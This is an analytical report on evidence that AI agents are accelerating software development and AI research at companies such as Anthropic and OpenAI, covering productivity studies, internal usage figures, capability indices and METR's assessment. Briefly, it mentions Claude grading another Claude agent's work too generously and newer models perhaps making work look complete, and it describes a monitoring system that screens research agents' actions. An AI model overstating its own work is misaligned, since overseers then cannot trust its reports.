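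He and colleagues found little sign that people inflated the count, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Human reviewers struggled to keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

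Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the people and programs approving the changes had become less strict, and neither measure would detect code that works now but will be hard to modify later. The researchers also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

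### From lines of code to finished software

Code in a merged pull request still has to be released before anyone can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to measure how much of the extra code reaches users. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the following 30 weeks.

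The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work under a programmer's supervision; and agents that work alone on a whole task. The table adds up the estimated effects of all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three tools, relative to before |
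|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have raised output by 180% when output is measured in commits, but by 30% when it is measured in releases. The release figure excludes any contribution from agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases, and it covers only programmers who had already been publishing them. It may therefore be somewhat low, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

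Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains at each stage. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on material from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that material can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and replacement is difficult. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. The limit rises if AI also does some of the checking, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

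Consumers may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications overall on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. More of the new applications had almost no users. These applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

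The average gain in commits also counts every programmer equally, so it can exceed the gain in total commits. Suppose one programmer goes from one commit a week to three, and another from 20 to 24. Their average gain is 110%, but together they make only 29% more commits. The least active quarter of programmers gained 217% from supervised agents, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Part of the estimated gain may also come from people adopting a tool just as they become busier. Programmers made 23% more commits in the long run after adopting Docker, a popular tool without AI.

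These complications may help explain why *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Their figure averages over a period when many people used AI lightly or not at all, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured people who had adopted it. The two studies also cover different tools, so neither figure refutes the other.

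### From ordinary software to AI research

Some of the same changes are visible in AI developers' public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, and found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share is probably higher, because AI use doesn't always leave a trace. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without these traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with them. The gap vanished when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it may come from a few very prolific users. The code that companies use to train their best models is mostly private, and people may review it differently.

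The programming studies could understate how much AI helps researchers. Much research code is new and short-lived, and at the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Researchers also don't need to attract app-store customers, so the weak demand for new applications has little bearing on their work. However, the main training system at a large AI company is probably more like the projects in METR's first trial, which were large, complicated, and full of details that only their long-standing engineers knew.

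A research team also has to wait for experiments and interpret the results, and none of these studies measured either. In the hypothetical laboratory that takes twelve weeks to double its algorithmic efficiency, coding takes four of those weeks. If AI made the coding 1.46 times as fast, the total would fall to 10.7 weeks, and progress would be about 12% faster. At the raw figure of 2.09, progress would be about 21% faster. Less careful review could reduce the gain by letting more bugs into the experiments.

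Why the gain grows over time also matters for a feedback loop. If better models are the cause, each new one could make its developers more productive than the last one did, but if the cause is practice, the gain should level off once people have learned to use the tools. In a study by He and colleagues, the gain rose with each programmer's use of AI, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. When they tested a made-up model release date, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues think that better models were the main cause. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The gain from autocomplete did not grow during a period when its model stayed the same, although autocomplete also gives people much less to learn.

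## What AI companies report about their own research

Most studies of programmers cover ordinary software. The companies that build the leading models have better records of how AI research itself is changing, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some of theirs in 2026. Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they describe. They also mostly report amounts of code, agent time and finished tasks, which can all rise much faster than the models improve.

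### Who writes the code at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been steady for the company's first four years. It started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026.

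The two figures are not quite consistent. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. That leaves 160 lines written by the engineer, 60% more than their daily output in 2024. This seems unlikely at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Some of the 160 are probably lines that Claude wrote but the company couldn't trace to it, or that other software generated. Anthropic gives both as reasons for calling its 80% figure conservative.

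But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose 17-fold with AI tools, while software releases rose by only 30%. Claude's share of the code could reach 80% without saving anyone time if engineers spent as long instructing it and checking its work as they used to spend typing. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to inflate the count. It also accepts that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

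Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. That figure doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

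### What staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that people do just because AI has made it easy. An example of such work is the more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

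Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same proportion as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, which is still large.

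Such a gain would have a smaller effect on the pace of research. In the hypothetical laboratory, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six weeks of human work and six weeks of computing time. If people did their work four times as fast, the total would fall from 12 weeks to 7.5, making progress 1.6 times as fast. If they worked 2.7 times as fast, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

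OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports median answers of 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

These answers give a rough estimate of uplift. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents must think that six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without them. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive. But a laboratory short of chips loses less than 40% of its output when it loses 40% of its staff. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, the gain would be about 1.3 times. Both estimates are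 well below Anthropic's fourfold figure and close to the gains in value that technical workers reported in METR's survey.

Asking people about a hypothetical trade is probably better than asking how much faster they feel, because it makes them think about what they would lose. Their answers still depend on their opinion of the agents, though, and nobody actually had to give up a colleague. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes another OpenAI poll with the same limitations. In that poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

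### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, give the definitions and the results for August:

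| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Little or nothing, up to limited help | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About 64% or slightly more |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

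In February the share at AL4 was less than 1%. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on about 90%, which includes the 26%.

The word "leads" overstates Claude's role at AL4, since a person still chooses the task, writes the prompt and supervises the work. The levels also have sharp boundaries. If Claude went from doing slightly less than most of a common task to slightly more, all of that work could move from "collaborates" to "leads", although the people involved would hardly notice a difference. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may therefore exaggerate how quickly Claude's abilities grew.

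The kind of work people do can also change. Suppose researchers used to lead 100 units of work themselves. They still do, but now they also have Claude do 35 units of cleanup and exploratory analysis that they would previously have skipped. Claude would then lead 35 of 135 units, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original work. Claude's actual share probably comes from a mixture of new work and old work handed over to it.

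Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. These records capture more of an agent's work than a researcher's, because an agent documents nearly everything it does, while a researcher may spend an afternoon thinking and write one sentence. Claude may also rate Claude's work too generously, as it did when an Anthropic engineer had one Claude agent test another's software. A constant bias would affect the 26% figure more than the upward trend, but the trend would also be wrong if newer models are better at making their work look complete.

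Even if the ratings were perfect, the index would be consistent with different speed-ups. For example, 100 hours of work from before AI, divided in the same proportions, would include 26 hours that Claude now leads, 64 on which it collaborates and 10 that people do alone. If supervising Claude takes a fifth of the old time on the work it leads, and collaboration halves the time on the work it shares, the job now takes about 47 hours, which is 2.1 times as fast. If collaboration saves no time, the job takes about 79 hours, which is 1.3 times as fast.

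Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI about how often its agents succeed. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, again with Claude as the judge. An outside assessment found that Anthropic's capabilities index had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but Naam criticises the company for making METR redact the most compelling evidence.

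### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company two goals, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026 it would have an AI that could help with research about as well as an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a stronger one that could work as a researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

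OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finishes only one in ten three-day tasks could meet it, even though that would be a poor record for an intern. In OpenAI's own data for the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and decided that it had met the goal, so the announcement adds little to the task data published with it.

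According to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter at an AI conference that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI's recruiters were speaking to young researchers at the same event.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI updated its figures in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

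To estimate success rates for its September report, OpenAI had another AI agent classify records of researchers' sessions by estimating how long each task would have taken a person and looking for evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

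A classifier can also label a wrong result as correct because the summary sounds confident. OpenAI's researchers complained that seemingly finished work sometimes contained mistakes that took a lot of effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the real success rates are lower than reported.

The results differ greatly between types of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and iXBT:

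| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication tasks as a whole | 69% |
| Analysis as a whole | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The whole set of rates is more believable because OpenAI published the lowest ones, which it had a commercial reason to leave out. The 29% rate for training environments is notable because reinforcement learning needs so many of them. Agents can produce environments in bulk, as attendees at the Georgetown workshop heard, but producing a sound one without help is harder.

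Because success rates vary so much between types of task, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring jobs and inference-code jobs, the average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the jobs were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that a change in the mix may explain part of the rise since March. But as agents improved, researchers also gave them longer and more ambitious jobs, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

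### Naam's 15-minute horizon

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's chart to question whether AI was close to running its own research. He notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. July looked much the same as the full period.

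Success on longer tasks then doubled or more between March and October, which seems to contradict a flat horizon. One way to check is to fit METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
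| Reported success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied success on a 7.5-minute task | 87% | 87% |

This calculation is rough because it uses long tasks to predict results on short ones. But the 87% is close to the 86% that OpenAI reported for the shortest tasks. The 80% horizon for October also matches Naam's November estimate of 16 minutes, which he reached after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

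Naam was right that the 80% horizon had barely moved, but the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same seven months, so the agents became much better at long tasks but hardly any better at short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months that outside groups estimated from METR's tests.

A likely explanation is that short tasks often fail because of problems that have little to do with the agent's ability, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. These failures greatly lower the 80% horizon. On the October curve, if one request in ten were impossible, the 80% horizon for the possible ones would be about 32 minutes instead of 16. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such failures, so they can't be the whole explanation, but they do make the 80% horizon a poor measure of how fast the models are improving.

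In October Google published a similar chart for its Gemini 4 Argon model, from which Naam derives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. He also finds that estimates based on general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing those estimates by ten to allow for METR's use of non-specialists still leaves them three or four times as long. Some of that gap is to be expected, since live work is messier than a benchmark.

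Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on who checks the work. An agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete ten in a row without supervision only about 11% of the time. This supports Naam's view that research without people is some way off.

A researcher who checks each result can benefit from an agent that succeeds much less than 80% of the time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes any failure from scratch. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating the task saves about 6% of the time on average. At October's 46%, it saves 29%, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. The agent's work could have gone from nearly useless to quite useful while the 80% horizon stayed at about 15 minutes.

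### Agent time and money

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. By October, each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The August and October figures can't be compared directly, because the October figure also counts weekends.

eWeek objects that the 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full workday to the total. Many of the agents also run at the same time. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

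The cost has risen just as fast. OpenAI values each researcher's use of agents at the prices it charges outside customers:

| Daily use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | More than $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Over 250 working days, the October median would come to $600,000 a year. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its list prices. Part of the rise may come from staff switching to a more expensive model. Willison notes that spending jumped in late July and guesses that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computers.

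High spending shows that staff find agents useful, although they don't pay for them personally and the company has encouraged their use. Further evidence of their usefulness is that researchers ask each other for help less often. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels fell during 2026, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run channel. One team stopped holding support sessions. The only obvious explanation is that agents were answering researchers' questions.

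Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. People already review so little of this work that the company depends on AI to notice when its research agents do something wrong.

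### From activity to better models

More code and more agent time should lead to more experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so some of the rise would have happened without agents.

The companies also give examples of what agents have achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of running them by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. This is consistent with the 25% success rate on inference code, because engineers can discard the failures and keep one good change. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres and is helping to translate large programs into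 a safer programming language. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* adds that thousands of Google employees use the model. These examples don't show how many attempts failed, and the memory saving is hard to judge without knowing how much memory Google has.

Capabilities have risen far less than agent use. OpenAI tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. iXBT reports that the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, OpenAI's recent pace is about 17% faster. Its researchers' use of agents multiplied over the same period, but much of that use is very recent, and improvements researchers found with agents in October may not yet have reached a released model.

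OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

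People may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's, and a few interviews can't establish a trend. But these interviews are some of the only evidence from inside a company on the choice of ideas. They also fit the usage data, in which high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. That fraction understates the agents' influence if a short suggestion can change an experiment, as one did for the researcher whose idea had not been working. OpenAI's staff still think they have better research taste than the agents. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that the advantage would last long.

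## Outside measurements of the pace of progress

Agent-hours and merged code measure what goes into AI research. To measure whether models are improving faster, researchers need scores that stay comparable from year to year even as tests become too easy, so they use a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, covers leading companies' public models. Anthropic's index, the AECI, also covers its unreleased models. The two seem to conflict. The best ECI score has risen steadily since 2024, but Anthropic's AECI scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

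### How a capabilities index works

Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who took different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In its usual form, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

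For example, if two hypothetical benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 150, and both have a = 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 would score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 155 would score 95% and 73%. The improvement adds 46 percentage points on the harder benchmark and 22 on the easier one, and the harder benchmark will remain useful after the easier one reaches its ceiling.

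A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because any benchmark it shares with other models links it to the rest. A summary by hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that Anthropic's index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines this data with Epoch's public data. Few scores connect the two datasets, so ten points on the AECI may not equal ten points on the ECI.

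To detect acceleration, researchers plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after. If the first rises by 14 points a year and the second by 21, progress has become 1.5 times as fast.

Errors in a few scores can easily distort this ratio. Epoch's score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which spans almost half a year of progress at recent rates. A point near the top of the scale may also represent less improvement than a point lower down. If a company's models go from 140 to 154 in one year and from 154 to 182 in the next, the pace of progress appears to have doubled. But if the benchmarks above 154 are only half as far apart as the index assumes, the second year's gain was also 14 points and the pace did not change.

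### The public frontier

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best public score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both accelerations began roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

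Since then the best ECI score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the months chosen. The rate stayed nearly constant even as companies began to use agents for much of their research. The agents may still have helped by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but the steady rate is evidence against the claim that AI has already made the whole field progress faster than it did in 2025.

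### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for acceleration that the public scores might miss (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal records and held about 15 interviews.

METR saw records that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, and past estimates of algorithmic efficiency. It also saw staff surveys, data on headcount, code and spending on agents, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met the team frequently.

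Three of the models were new and unreleased, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR dated models by when most employees could use them. A public index can only use release dates, so it will record a model's progress late if the company keeps the model private for several months.

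METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's disclosures about its independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also depends on companies for future access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could endanger it.

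### How much faster?

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR made other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'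 models.

A one-time jump can also look like a change in slope. If a company that normally gains 14 points a year releases an unusually large model that adds another six, its gain that year is 20 points, 1.4 times the usual amount. If it then returns to 14 points a year, the average over the two years falls to 1.2 times the usual rate.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's scores appeared to jump. A discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's analysis, which fitted a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 scored one point above the trend, within the margin of error. One commenter concluded that Mythos could not have sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus. That was reasonable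 at the time, although Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that it would have had little chance to benefit from it.

The unreleased models make a lasting change of slope more likely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. dprkay also notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If each pair came from the same pretraining run, as dprkay suspects, the new models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

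Anthropic had already published its own estimates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his Substack, thezvi, that the Opus 5.5 card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

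| Estimate for Anthropic | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

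The Opus 5.5 card's figure of "at least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it is compatible with a doubling but doesn't establish one. Nearly all these estimates point to some acceleration. The evidence for a full doubling is weaker and depends a good deal on the newest models.

METR also based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it couldn't publish, and its team wasn't unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks. The AECI, like METR's original time horizons, favours work that a program can check, and in METR's November tests agents were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. But METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

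The result surprised many people, including METR's team, who hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Ruling out more training compute

A company can make better models just by training them with more compute, but if compute keeps growing at the same rate, it adds about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why scores would rise faster. METR compared the contributions of compute, data and better algorithms, and is confident that the growth of training compute did not accelerate.

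If compute contributes the same amount as before, doubling the pace of progress requires everything else to contribute more than twice as much. For example, if half of Anthropic's earlier 14 points a year came from more compute, everything else contributed seven. If the total rises to 28 points while compute still contributes seven, everything else must contribute 21, three times as much as before. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely partly because it would require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute.

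That input need not be AI. METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. The company also had more money to spend on chips and staff. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

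Other staff gave AI more of the credit. One said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its rough guess for AI's share is 80%. METR based this estimate on interviews, surveys and internal figures. It had no controlled comparison, which would have required Anthropic to do the same research with the same staff and chips but without agents.

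The 80% refers to the acceleration, and it's easy to read too much into it. Newsroom America describes the study as claiming that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without that additional help from AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation shows how much the answer depends on the two uncertain numbers:

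| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.1 times |

These figures include only the help AI has added since the earlier period. AI was already doing some of the work in 2025, so its total effect would be somewhat larger.

### A twelvefold gain for staff

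Anthropic's employees reported a much greater effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in May. It objected to one survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

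Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, the pace of progress could have changed much less. In the hypothetical laboratory that needs six weeks of human work and six weeks of chip time for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, a twelvefold gain in human productivity would cut the human work to half a week. The total would fall from 12 weeks to 6.5, making progress 1.8 times as fast. A sixfold gain would have made it 1.7 times as fast, so going from sixfold to twelvefold would add only about 8%. Outsiders do not know how Anthropic's time divides between human work and waiting, but some waiting of this kind is the most likely reason that the polls and the index differ so much.

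### Autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it might soon be able to.

METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months. It found no strong evidence of a coming limit in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

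Mowshowitz draws a much stronger conclusion, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that he sees no clear bottleneck. But METR's evidence is about whether progress can continue for another year. A company could keep up its new pace for that long even if its models did not learn to choose research directions and each model sped up work on the next by no more than the previous one did.

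### What readers can't check

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and point out where they depended on removed material.

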